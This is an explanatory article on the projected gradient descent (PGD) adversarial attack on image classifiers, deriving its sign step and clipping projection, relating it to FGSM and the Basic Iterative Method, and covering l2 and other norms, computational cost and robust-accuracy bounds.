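# The projected gradient descent (PGD) attack and its equivalence to the Basic Iterative Method

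## What problem does an adversarial attack solve?

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a method for finding small changes to an input that cause a neural network to misclassify it. In image recognition, where most of the research has been done, the changes are often too faint for a person to notice. Researchers use PGD to measure how easily an attacker could fool a model and to generate training examples that make a model harder to fool.

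*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM), which changes the input in a single step. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) introduced the Basic Iterative Method (BIM), which repeats that step many times at a smaller size. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) described the repeated version as "essentially" projected gradient descent (PGD), ran it from random starting points, and made PGD the standard attack for training and testing robust classifiers.

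All three methods are attempts at the same optimisation problem.

### The classifier, its loss and its gradient

An image classifier takes a list of pixel values, x, and returns a probability for each of k classes. Its prediction is the class with the highest probability. The function depends on a large set of numbers, the weights θ, which training adjusts. For an image whose correct class is y, the usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss:

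L(θ, x, y) = −log p(y | x)

Here p(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3.

A high loss does not always mean a wrong prediction. With two classes, the prediction is wrong exactly when the loss exceeds log 2, about 0.69. With ten classes, a loss below 0.69 still guarantees a correct prediction and a loss above log 10, about 2.30, guarantees a wrong one, but in between the outcome depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other nine classes. Attacks maximise the loss because it varies continuously with the pixels and so has a useful gradient, while the predicted class changes only in jumps.

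Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attack keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input, ∇ₓL(θ, x, y). This vector has one entry for each pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. If the entry for some pixel is 0.03, brightening the pixel by one unit raises the loss by roughly 0.03. Backpropagation computes this gradient in one pass through the network, just as it computes the weight gradients during training.

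Computing the gradient requires the model's weights. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has complete access to the model, including its architecture and parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs. A black-box attacker can still compute a perturbation on a substitute network and try it on the target, but this tends to work less well. Mądry and colleagues tested a robustly trained network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images in ten classes. Its accuracy against FGSM was 56.1% when the attack used the network's own gradients and 67.0% when it used those of a separately trained copy. White-box access therefore makes for a more demanding test, and developers testing their own models already have it.

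### What counts as a small change

The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). It means an input x + δ that the model misclassifies, where the perturbation δ stays within stated limits. Kurakin and colleagues call every image that an attack produces "adversarial", even if the model classifies it correctly. The stricter sense is more useful for counting successes.

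The limits usually take the form of a norm, a measure of the length of δ. Two are common:

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single pixel value.
- The ℓ₂ norm is ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

The ball of radius ε around x is the set of points whose distance from x is at most ε. Its shape depends on the norm used to measure distance. Suppose an image has two pixels, x = (100, 150), on a scale from 0 to 255, and ε = 8. The ℓ∞ ball is a square because the first pixel can take any value from 92 to 108 and the second any value from 142 to 158, independently of each other. The ℓ₂ ball is a disc of radius 8 that fits inside the square. Adding the perturbation (6, 5) to x gives a point in both balls, since its ℓ₂ norm is 7.8. Adding (8, 8), which has ℓ∞ norm 8, gives a corner of the square, but this point is outside the disc because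 the perturbation's ℓ₂ norm is 11.3.

The difference grows with the number of pixels. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a corner of its ℓ∞ ball of radius 8 lies at an ℓ₂ distance of about 443 from the centre. Interpreting a value of ε therefore requires knowing the norm, as well as the pixel scale.

### Attack as constrained maximisation

With these pieces the problem takes one line:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

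The weights θ, the image x and the label y stay fixed, and only δ varies. For images, x + δ must also stay within the pixel range of 0 to 255, so a pixel at 252 can rise by at most 3, even if ε is larger. Mądry and colleagues call this problem the inner maximisation because, in their account of adversarial training, it sits inside an outer problem of choosing weights that make the maximum loss small.

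Szegedy and colleagues had instead fixed the outcome, a particular wrong class, and looked for the perturbation with the smallest ℓ₂ norm that produced it. Anyone who could solve the fixed-size problem exactly could also find the smallest successful perturbation by trying larger and smaller values of ε. Fixing ε has the practical advantage of applying the same limit to every image and every model.

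Neither version is easy to solve exactly, because the loss of a neural network is not a concave function of δ. If it were, the loss would form a single dome, and any uphill path that stayed inside the ball would lead to the top. Instead, the loss can have many separate peaks within one ball, and the gradient at a point gives no information about peaks elsewhere.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) gives an example of how hard this problem can be. A ReLU unit, the most common building block of such networks, outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, so two of them can compute an absolute value: ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a) = |a|. Given any graph, we can treat each node as a pixel with a value between 0 and 1 and build a network that outputs the sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all the edges. The output is convex in each pixel separately, so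 some maximum has every pixel at 0 or 1, and there the sum counts the edges whose two ends differ. Maximising the output therefore means dividing the nodes into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. This is the MAX-CUT problem, which is NP-hard, and no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time. The permitted region is an ordinary one, the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5 around a uniformly grey image.

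An uphill search can get stuck below the maximum even with only four pixels joined in a ring. The pattern (1, 0, 1, 0) gives the maximum output, 4. The pattern (1, 1, 0, 0) gives 2, and no combination of small pixel changes raises it. If the output is the score of a wrong class, so that the loss rises with it, an attack that only moves uphill can stop there with half the maximum score.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues showed in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), Wurm classifies the problem of deciding whether a network's outputs stay within given bounds for every input in a box as co-NP-complete. The "co-" means that a single bad input, which is what an attack looks for, is enough to refute a claim of safety and can be checked quickly, but there is no known way to give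 a comparably short proof for every network that is safe.

These statements concern the worst case, and Soltanalian is explicit that they do not make typical trained networks hard. Exact solvers have improved a great deal but still run out of time. The annual competition for such tools sets a time limit on every problem and awards nothing for a timeout. Its organisers, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, still call neural network verification an open problem. For most networks of practical size, the alternative is an approximate search.

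### FGSM: one step on a linear approximation

The cheapest approximation replaces the loss by a linear function, which has no peaks to get lost among. Write g for the gradient ∇ₓL(θ, x, y) and d for the number of pixel values. Near x,

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d

The first term on the right does not involve δ, so only the sum matters. Under an ℓ∞ limit each δᵢ may take any value from −ε to ε regardless of the others, and the problem splits into d separate problems of one variable. The product gᵢδᵢ can never exceed ε|gᵢ|, and it reaches that value when δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ. Putting the pixels back together gives

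δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

This is FGSM, which solves the linearised problem exactly apart from the pixel range, which implementations enforce by clipping the result. The predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the |gᵢ|. For a two-pixel image with gradient (0.03, −0.01) and ε = 8, FGSM gives δ = (8, −8) and a predicted rise of 0.32. The second pixel has a third of the influence of the first but moves just as far, because the ℓ∞ norm limits each pixel's change separately.

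The sum also explains why imperceptible changes can have large effects. If the entries of g have average magnitude m, the predicted rise is εmd, which grows in proportion to the number of pixels d even though each pixel still changes by only ε. Goodfellow and colleagues made this argument for linear models and concluded that adversarial examples do not require unusual nonlinearity in the network.

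FGSM is exact for some models, including logistic regression. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum of the pixels and passes it through a fixed increasing function, so the perturbation that pushes the sum furthest towards the wrong class also maximises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% under FGSM with ε = 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

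### When the loss curves

A deep network's loss is a nonlinear function of its input, but FGSM takes a single full-size step based on the gradient at the starting point. Suppose that a two-class model's loss depends on one pixel as 0.68 + 0.02δ − 0.005δ², with ε = 8. The slope at δ = 0 is positive, so FGSM moves to δ = 8, where the linear approximation gives a loss of 0.84. The actual loss there is 0.52, lower than on the clean image. FGSM misses the adversarial example at δ = 2, where the loss is 0.70, just above the misclassification threshold of 0.69.

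The linear approximation tends to get worse with distance from x. Andriushchenko and Flammarion point out in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) that, among perturbations with the same ℓ∞ norm, the approximation is more accurate for those with a smaller ℓ₂ norm. FGSM normally lands on a corner of the ℓ∞ ball, where the ℓ₂ distance from x is largest.

This can matter a great deal, depending on how the model was trained. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio trained a network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, partly using examples from a one-step attack. At ε = 8, it classified 74.5% of images correctly against that kind of attack but only 23.5% against BIM. An ordinary network trained without adversarial examples did slightly better against BIM, at 26.4%. An iterative attack that aimed for the least likely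 class reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy to 3.0%.

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) examined the same network in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* and found that its loss curved sharply near the data points. They compared the directions of one-step and multi-step perturbations by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average similarity was 0.13 for an ordinary network and 0.02 for the one trained on one-step examples. The latter's gradients were larger on average, 0.17 against 0.10, so they had not vanished, but they pointed in unhelpful directions. This is a case of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but the model's gradients do not lead to them.

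BIM and PGD address this problem by taking several smaller steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. The extra steps add little where the loss is nearly linear. *SORA* (2026), a paper on fast adversarial training, tests for this using the cosine similarity between the gradients at PGD's first two iterations. High similarity suggests that a single step would have found much the same perturbation.

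### Robust accuracy is an upper bound

Researchers usually summarise an attack's results as robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. The aim is to measure worst-case accuracy, the share of test inputs for which no permitted perturbation causes an error. Running the model on an adversarial example confirms the error for that input, but a failed attack does not show that no such example exists, because the search may have stopped at a poor local maximum of the loss or followed a misleading gradient. Robust accuracy counts every input on which the attack fails as correct, so it is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy.

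The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues shows how much accuracy under attack depends on the attacker's effort. The network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. With ε = 8, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps.

For an undefended network, the attack's upper bound on robust accuracy is often tight because it is already close to zero. Doldo and colleagues, in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025), report that a median of three iterations was enough to fool an ImageNet model at ε = 4/255, and that a small amount of computation can often drive the robust accuracy of such models close to zero. The bound's tightness is mainly in doubt for models that appear to resist attack.

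The error in the bound can be measured directly on small networks. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) wrote the attack problem as a set of linear constraints with yes-or-no variables, one for each ReLU unit that could be on or off within the ball, and solved it exactly. They applied this to small convolutional networks for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, after training them to resist perturbations in the ℓ∞ ball. At ε = 0.1, PGD found errors on 4.11% of test images and the exact solver found errors on 4.38%. At ε = 0.4, PGD found errors on 39.22% and the solver on 48.98%, so PGD alone would have put that network's robust accuracy at 60.8% when it was actually 51.0%. PGD was most likely to miss when the nearest adversarial example lay just inside the ball.

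## How does PGD work when every pixel has the same limit?

Under an ℓ∞ limit, each step of PGD moves every pixel value up or down by the same amount, α. If a step takes a pixel value past its limit, the attack moves it back to the limit.

### The algorithm

The attack needs the model's weights θ, a clean image x with its correct label y, the radius ε, the step size α and the number of steps T. Pixel values here run from 0 to 1.

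1. Choose a starting point x⁰, either the clean image or a random point of the ball around it. Set t = 0.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point: g = ∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y).
3. Take the sign of each entry of g, which is 1, −1 or 0.
4. Move every pixel value by α in the direction of its sign: u = xᵗ + α · sign(g).
5. Project: let xᵗ⁺¹ be the image nearest to u whose values all lie within ε of those of x and between 0 and 1.
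6. Add 1 to t. If t is less than T, go back to line 2. Otherwise return xᵀ.

Torchattacks, a PyTorch library of attacks, implements PGD this way, with defaults of ε = 8/255, α = 2/255 and 10 steps from a random start. For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of size 0.01 with ε = 0.3. For training on CIFAR-10, they used 7 steps of size 2 with ε = 8, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. In each case Tα is larger than ε, so a pixel that keeps moving in one direction can reach its limit from its clean value.

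A pixel value whose gradient is exactly zero does not change. This is usually harmless, but if every entry of the gradient is zero, the attack cannot move. The MAX-CUT network described earlier, which adds up |xᵢ − xⱼ| over the edges of a graph, has this problem at the uniformly grey image. All the differences there are zero, and standard software assigns a ReLU unit a slope of zero when its input is zero. PGD started at the grey image would therefore never leave it, even though no image gives a lower output. A random start avoids the problem.

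A targeted attack tries to make the model predict a chosen wrong class by minimising the loss computed with that class as the label. SecML-Torch's *Targeted vs. Untargeted PGD attacks* demonstrates this with "dog" as the target. The algorithm changes only in line 2, which uses the target label instead of y, and line 4, which subtracts α · sign(g) instead of adding it.

### Why an uphill search is called descent

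Textbooks on optimisation usually state problems as minimisation, and maximising L is the same as minimising −L. A descent step on −L subtracts the gradient of −L, so the two minus signs cancel:

x − α∇(−L) = x + α∇L

Because sign(−g) = −sign(g), a signed descent step on the negative loss is the same as a signed ascent step on the loss. Mądry and colleagues accordingly describe the attack as projected gradient descent "on the negative loss function". The attack is still called PGD, although the update ascends the loss, as *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (2025) notes. In the course notes *Adversarial*, Wong (2022) uses the name "projected steepest descent", which fits the sign step better.

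The equation in the fourth version of the paper by Mądry and colleagues can also mislead. It reads

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sgn(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)))

where Π is the projection onto the permitted region and sgn is the sign. The gradient appears at x, the clean image, when it should appear at xᵗ, the current point. Taken literally, the formula would repeat the same step T times. Starting from the clean image, with Tα at least ε, it would end exactly where FGSM does, and the extra iterations would achieve nothing. The lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, have the gradient at the current point, which is how implementations compute it.

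The one-pixel loss used earlier to show how FGSM can fail, 0.68 + 0.02δ − 0.005δ² with ε = 8, shows how the literal formula and the actual algorithm differ. With α = 1 and a start at δ = 0, the literal formula moves the pixel up by 1 at every step until it reaches δ = 8, where FGSM also ends. The actual algorithm evaluates the slope, 0.02 − 0.01δ, at the current δ before each step. It moves to δ = 1 and then to δ = 2, the adversarial example that FGSM missed, and stays there because the slope is zero.

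### The sign step is the steepest ascent

Line 3 discards the size of every gradient entry because the sign step is the steepest ascent step under an ℓ∞ limit. Among all steps of a given length, it gives the largest predicted rise in the loss.

The steepest step depends on how we measure length. In the ℓ∞ norm, a step v has length at most α if |vᵢ| ≤ α for every i. The best such step solves the same linearised problem as FGSM, with α in place of ε and the current point in place of the clean image. The solution is therefore vᵢ = α · sign(gᵢ), and the predicted rise in the loss is α(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_d|). This solution is unique if no gᵢ is zero.

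FGSM is therefore a single step of PGD from the clean image with α = ε, as the tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* notes. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) gives a general form of PGD in which each step takes the steepest direction for the chosen norm. Under an ℓ₂ limit, that direction is the rescaled gradient.

A sign step can have a much larger predicted rise in loss than a raw gradient step when a few pixels have much larger gradients than the rest. Suppose an image has 3,072 pixel values, one with a gradient of 10 and the others with a gradient of 1. The sign step changes every value by α, for a predicted rise of 3,081α. A raw gradient step, scaled so that its largest change is also α, changes the other 3,071 values by only α/10 each, for a predicted rise of about 317α.

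Mądry and colleagues gave a more practical reason for using the sign: it makes the step size easier to choose. The gradient's size depends heavily on the model's confidence. In a two-class model, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss equals 1 − p times the gradient of the wrong class's score advantage, where p is the probability of the correct class. The factor 1 − p is 0.5 for an undecided model and 0.001 for one that is 99.9% confident in the correct class. If the score gradient is the same for both, a raw gradient step is 500 times shorter on the confident model, where the attack has furthest to go. A sign step is the same length on both models.

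Using only the gradient's sign also keeps the batch size from affecting the step size. Libraries often average the loss over a batch of images, which divides each image's gradient by the batch size. An attack that used the raw gradient would then take shorter steps on larger batches unless the code corrected for it, but the division does not change the gradient's signs.

### Projection is clipping

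The projection of a point u onto a set is the point z in the set that minimises the Euclidean distance ‖z − u‖₂. Finding z requires solving a separate optimisation problem for many sets, but takes only one line of code for the ℓ∞ ball.

A point z lies in the ball around x if xᵢ − ε ≤ zᵢ ≤ xᵢ + ε for every i. Its squared distance from u is

(z₁ − u₁)² + (z₂ − u₂)² + … + (z_d − u_d)²

Each term of this sum involves a single pixel value, and so does each constraint, so we can minimise the terms one at a time. There are three cases:

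- If uᵢ lies between xᵢ − ε and xᵢ + ε, setting zᵢ = uᵢ makes the term zero.
- If uᵢ is above xᵢ + ε, the term shrinks as zᵢ rises towards uᵢ, so the best permitted value is xᵢ + ε.
- If uᵢ is below xᵢ − ε, the best permitted value is xᵢ − ε by the same argument.

Together these cases give zᵢ = min(max(uᵢ, xᵢ − ε), xᵢ + ε), which clips each coordinate separately. Each case has only one best value, so the projection is unique.

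Clipping reduces only the pixel changes that exceed the limit. With ε = 0.10, it turns the perturbation (0.12, 0.04) into (0.10, 0.04). Scaling the whole perturbation down until it fits would give roughly (0.10, 0.033), which is further from (0.12, 0.04) and reduces the second pixel's change even though it was already within the limit.

The pixel range adds the condition 0 ≤ zᵢ ≤ 1. Together, the two limits restrict each zᵢ to the interval from max(0, xᵢ − ε) to min(1, xᵢ + ε), which is never empty because it contains xᵢ. The permitted region is still a box, though not necessarily centred on x, and the proof above works for any box. A single clip to the combined limits is therefore the exact projection. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (Tao, Long and colleagues, 2025) also uses this identity.

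Torchattacks instead clips twice, first to the ball and then to the pixel range, which gives the same result. If uᵢ is above the combined upper limit, applying the two upper limits in turn leaves the smaller one, which is the combined limit. The lower limits work the same way. This equivalence depends on the shape of the ball. Croce and Hein show that it fails for the ℓ₁ norm, the sum of the absolute changes, where projecting onto the ball and then clipping can stop the attack from reaching part of the permitted region.

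The step is also still optimal after clipping. If gᵢ is positive, the linear approximation rises with the pixel value, so the best choice is the largest value that the step size, ε and the pixel range all allow. Adding α and then clipping gives that value. If gᵢ is negative, subtracting α and then clipping gives the smallest allowed value, which is the best choice in that case. One iteration of PGD therefore maximises the linear approximation exactly, subject to all three limits. Chan (2020) derives the update this way, by repeated linearisation, using the step limit and the pixel range.

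### A two-pixel example

Take an image with two pixel values, x = (0.50, 0.02), and let ε = 0.10 and α = 0.04. The first value can range from 0.40 to 0.60, but the second can range only from 0 to 0.12 because pixel values can't be negative. Suppose the gradient is (3.0, −0.2) everywhere in this region, so its sign is always (1, −1). PGD starts from the clean image.

| Iteration | After the sign step | After clipping | Total rise in loss |
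|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.54, −0.02) | (0.54, 0) | 0.124 |
| 2 | (0.58, −0.04) | (0.58, 0) | 0.244 |
| 3 | (0.62, −0.04) | (0.60, 0) | 0.304 |

The second pixel reaches zero at the first iteration, and clipping returns it there each time. The first pixel moves two full steps and is then 0.02 short of its limit, so clipping cuts the third step in half. A fourth step would give (0.64, −0.04), which clipping would return to (0.60, 0).

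The attack has stopped changing the image because each pixel is already at the limit its gradient points towards. In general, PGD stops when this is true of every pixel with a nonzero gradient. Any local maximum of a smooth loss within the box meets this condition, but so do some points that are not maxima.

FGSM would have reached the same point in one step, by moving to (0.60, −0.08) and clipping. PGD's extra iterations can reach a different point only if the gradient's sign changes for at least one pixel between the clean image and the points that the attack visits. Changes in the gradient's magnitude alone have no effect.

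### The textbook method uses the raw gradient

In optimisation theory, the projected gradient method has the update

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y))

with no sign function. When Mądry and colleagues explain their choice of PGD by calling it the standard method for large-scale constrained optimisation, the description strictly fits this version. Tao and colleagues observe that sign-based updates are otherwise popular mainly in distributed optimisation, where sending only the signs saves communication between machines.

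On the two-pixel example with the same α, the textbook method's first step is 0.04 × (3.0, −0.2) = (0.12, −0.008). This would push the first pixel past its limit, so clipping gives (0.60, 0.012). The next two iterations give (0.60, 0.004) and (0.60, 0). Both methods reach the same point after three iterations, but the textbook method moves the influential pixel to its limit in the first iteration and the other pixel to its limit only in the third.

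The two methods take the same number of iterations only because the gradient happens to be this size. If the gradient were a thousand times smaller everywhere, (0.003, −0.0002), the sign method would produce the same three iterates. The textbook method would need 834 iterations to bring the first pixel to its limit and 2,500 for the second, unless the attacker increased α.

Tao and colleagues give the exact relationship between the two methods. For any non-zero gradient entry, sign(gᵢ) = gᵢ/|gᵢ|, so a sign step of size α is a raw gradient step in which pixel i has its own step size, α/|gᵢ|. In the example, these step sizes are about 0.013 for the first pixel and 0.2 for the second. PGD is thus a projected gradient method that resets each pixel's step size at every iteration, using only the current gradient.

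PGD and the textbook method have the same stopping points, because under either rule a clipped step leaves a pixel unchanged only if its gradient is zero or points past a limit the pixel has already reached. Near a maximum inside the box, the raw gradient shrinks and the textbook steps shrink with it, whereas a sign step keeps its full length and can jump back and forth across the maximum. The textbook method's convergence guarantees therefore do not apply to PGD, even for problems with a single peak. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023) questions whether discarding the gradient's magnitudes is necessary, but acknowledges that sign-based attacks remain the usual choice under an ℓ∞ limit.

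### What an attack costs

Almost all the computation is in line 2, which takes one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. The remaining lines are simple arithmetic on the pixel values. An attack of T steps therefore takes T forward and T backward passes, plus one more forward pass to check whether the final image fools the model.

| Attack on one image | Forward passes | Backward passes |
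|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2 | 1 |
| PGD with 20 steps | 21 | 20 |
| PGD with 100 steps and 20 random starts | 2,020 | 2,000 |

Mądry and colleagues used the setting that takes the most computation of these in their tests on MNIST. Applying PGD with 20 steps to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 takes 210,000 forward passes and 200,000 backward passes, counting each image separately.

The steps of one run have to happen in order, because each gradient depends on where the previous step ended. Different images and random starts can run in parallel. Memory use need not grow with the number of steps, since each gradient is computed only at the current point. Torchattacks detaches the image from the record of earlier computations after every step, so each backward pass covers only the current step.

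An evaluator who only wants to know whether the attack succeeds can stop as soon as the model misclassifies the image. Checking for this requires no extra computation, because the forward pass in line 2 already gives the model's prediction at the current point. Stopping early saves the most computation on images that are easy to attack. If the model continues to classify an image correctly, the attack must run every step of every run. Accurate estimates for robust models may require allowing thousands of iterations, according to *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*.

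## How does PGD change under the l_2 norm and other norms?

Changing the norm changes two lines of the algorithm, the step and the projection. Under an ℓ₂ limit, the step follows the gradient instead of its sign, and the projection scales down the whole perturbation instead of clipping each pixel.

### The ℓ₂ update

Let g be the gradient of the loss at the current image xᵗ. One iteration works as follows:

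1. Divide the gradient by its length and move a distance α in that direction: u = xᵗ + α · g/‖g‖₂.
2. Measure the perturbation so far: r = ‖u − x‖₂.
3. If r is greater than ε, scale the perturbation back to length ε: xᵗ⁺¹ = x + (ε/r)(u − x). Otherwise keep u.

Dividing the gradient by its ℓ2 length keeps every step the same size, as taking the sign does under ℓ∞. The code must divide separately for each image in a batch and guard against a gradient of exactly zero.

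Values of ε for ℓ₂ are not comparable with those for ℓ∞. On CIFAR-10, Croce and Hein give 8/255 as the standard ℓ∞ radius and 0.5 as the standard ℓ₂ radius. An ℓ₂ perturbation of length 0.5 spread evenly over 3,072 pixel values changes each by only 0.009, or 2.3 on the 0 to 255 scale. On ImageNet, *DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) used an ℓ₂ radius of ε = 1 with 40 steps of size 0.1.

### Why scaling back is the projection

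Unlike in the ℓ∞ case, scaling the perturbation down gives the nearest point in the ℓ₂ ball. We can prove this using only the triangle inequality.

Suppose u lies outside the ball, at distance r > ε from x. The scaled point lies on the straight line from x to u, at distance ε from x, so its distance from u is r − ε. Now take any point z in the ball. Going from x to u by way of z cannot be shorter than going directly:

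r ≤ ‖z − x‖₂ + ‖u − z‖₂ ≤ ε + ‖u − z‖₂

Therefore ‖u − z‖₂ is at least r − ε, so no point of the ball is closer to u than the scaled point. Equality holds only if z is on the segment from x to u at distance ε from x, so the nearest point is unique.

Under ℓ∞, a clipped step is still the best permitted step, but under ℓ₂ a rescaled step may not be. Suppose ε = 0.10, α = 0.05, the current perturbation is (0.10, 0) and the gradient points along the second pixel. PGD moves to (0.10, 0.05) and scales back to about (0.0894, 0.0447). The perturbation (0.0875, 0.0484) is also within the step limit and the ball, and it changes the second pixel more. PGD still makes progress here, but slightly less than the best permitted step would.

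### The two-pixel example again

The earlier example had x = (0.50, 0.02), ε = 0.10, α = 0.04 and a gradient of (3.0, −0.2) everywhere. The gradient's length is 3.007, so each ℓ₂ step is 0.04 × (0.998, −0.067), or about (0.0399, −0.0027).

| Iteration | Perturbation after the step | After scaling | Total rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.0399, −0.0027) | (0.0399, −0.0027) | 0.120 |
| 2 | (0.0798, −0.0053) | (0.0798, −0.0053) | 0.241 |
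| 3 | (0.1197, −0.0080) | (0.0998, −0.0067) | 0.301 |

The third step takes the perturbation to length 0.12, and scaling brings it back to 0.10. A fourth step would point in the same direction, and scaling would undo it.

The first pixel's change is 15 times the second's, the same ratio as their gradients. Under ℓ∞, the second pixel changed as fast as the first because each had its own limit. An ℓ₂ limit covers all pixels together, so a larger change to one leaves less for the others, and the larger changes go to the pixels that affect the loss more.

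The choice of norm also affects when extra iterations help. Under ℓ∞, they help only if some entry of the gradient changes sign, but under ℓ₂ a change in the relative sizes of the entries is enough, because it changes the step's direction. If no pixel reaches the limit of its range, the ℓ₂ attack stops moving once it is on the surface of the ball and the gradient points in the same direction as the perturbation.

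### The ball and the pixel range together

The perturbations in the table never took a pixel below 0 or above 1. When one does, the perturbed image must still be kept within both the ball and the pixel range, and the simplest way is to rescale the perturbation and then clip the pixels.

The result is always a permitted image. Each pixel's clean value lies inside the pixel range, so clipping never moves a pixel further from its clean value, and the l_2 norm of the perturbation cannot grow. But the result is not, in general, the permitted image nearest to u, and this error can persist however long the attack runs.

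To see this, keep the same image, ε and α, but let the gradient be (4, −3) everywhere. Each step is now (0.032, −0.024), and the second pixel can fall by only 0.02. The attack settles at a different perturbation depending on how it enforces the limits:

| Method | Final perturbation | Length | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescale, then clip | (0.0944, −0.0200) | 0.0965 | 0.438 |
| Clip, then rescale | (0.0989, −0.0151) | 0.1000 | 0.441 |
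| Exact projection | (0.0980, −0.0200) | 0.1000 | 0.452 |

Only the exact projection reaches the maximum. Rescaling first reduces the first pixel's change to allow for a decrease in the second pixel. Clipping then cancels that decrease, so part of the allowed l_2 distance goes unused. Clipping first uses the full distance but divides it poorly among the pixels. Both methods get closer to the maximum as the step size α shrinks. The CleverHans attack library clips to the pixel range, rescales, and then clips again to remove rounding errors.

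The exact projection has a simple form. We want the z that minimises ‖z − u‖₂² with ‖z − x‖₂ ≤ ε and every pixel in range. Adding a penalty λ‖z − x‖₂² for distance from the clean image splits the problem into one small problem per pixel, whose solution is

zᵢ = clip(xᵢ + s(uᵢ − xᵢ)), with s = 1/(1 + λ)

where clip restricts the value to between 0 and 1. This is rescaling followed by clipping, with a different scale factor. The usual method picks s so that the perturbation has length ε before clipping. The exact one picks s so that it has length ε afterwards, or sets s = 1 if clipping alone brings u into the ball. At the exact method's resting point in the example, that means a factor of 0.754 instead of 0.729. The length after clipping never falls as s rises, so a bisection search finds the right value.

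*Machine Learning Optimization Algorithms & Portfolio Allocation* (2019) describes another method, Dykstra's algorithm, which alternates between rescaling and clipping. Before each operation, it adds back whatever that operation removed in the previous round. These corrections make the sequence converge to the nearest permitted image, whereas plain alternation would find a permitted image that may not be the nearest.

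### The steepest step for any norm

The sign step and the normalised gradient step are two cases of one formula. For p ≥ 1, the ℓ_p norm of a step v is (|v₁|ᵖ + … + |v_d|ᵖ)^(1/p), and the ℓ∞ norm is its limit as p grows. The dual of the ℓ_p norm is the ℓ_q norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1, so ℓ₂ is its own dual, and ℓ₁ and ℓ∞ are dual to each other.

Hölder's inequality bounds the predicted rise in the loss, g₁v₁ + … + g_dv_d, by ‖g‖_q · ‖v‖_p. A step of ℓ_p length α can therefore raise the linear approximation by at most α‖g‖_q. For p greater than 1, the step that achieves this is

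vᵢ = α · sign(gᵢ) · (|gᵢ|/‖g‖_q)^(q−1)

With p = 2 the exponent is 1, and the formula gives αg/‖g‖₂. With p = ∞ the exponent is 0, every pixel moves by α, and only the signs remain. As p falls towards 1, the exponent grows without limit and the largest gradient entry crowds out the rest. For the gradient (3.0, −0.2):

| Norm of the step | Dual norm | First pixel's change relative to the second's | Predicted rise for each unit of α |
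|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | ℓ₁ | 1 | 3.20 |
| ℓ₄ | ℓ_4/3 | 2.5 | 3.06 |
| ℓ₂ | ℓ₂ | 15 | 3.01 |
| ℓ₁ | ℓ∞ | only the first moves | 3.00 |

The formula gives only the step, not the projection. Euclidean projection onto an ℓ_p ball is easy to compute for p = 2 and p = ∞, but it has no closed form for most other values of p.

### Why ℓ₁ needs a different attack

The ℓ₁ norm adds up the absolute changes, so a change of a given size counts the same in any pixel. The steepest ℓ₁ step therefore changes only the pixel with the largest gradient, even if another pixel's gradient is almost as large. For example, if the gradient is (3.00, 2.99), the step changes only the first pixel.

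This makes the attack very slow. Starting from a clean CIFAR-10 image, 100 iterations can change at most 100 of its 3,072 values. The PGD code in CleverHans accepts the ℓ₁ norm as a setting but then raises an error. The error message says that such a step "changes only one pixel at a time" and recommends the library's SparseL1Descent attack instead.

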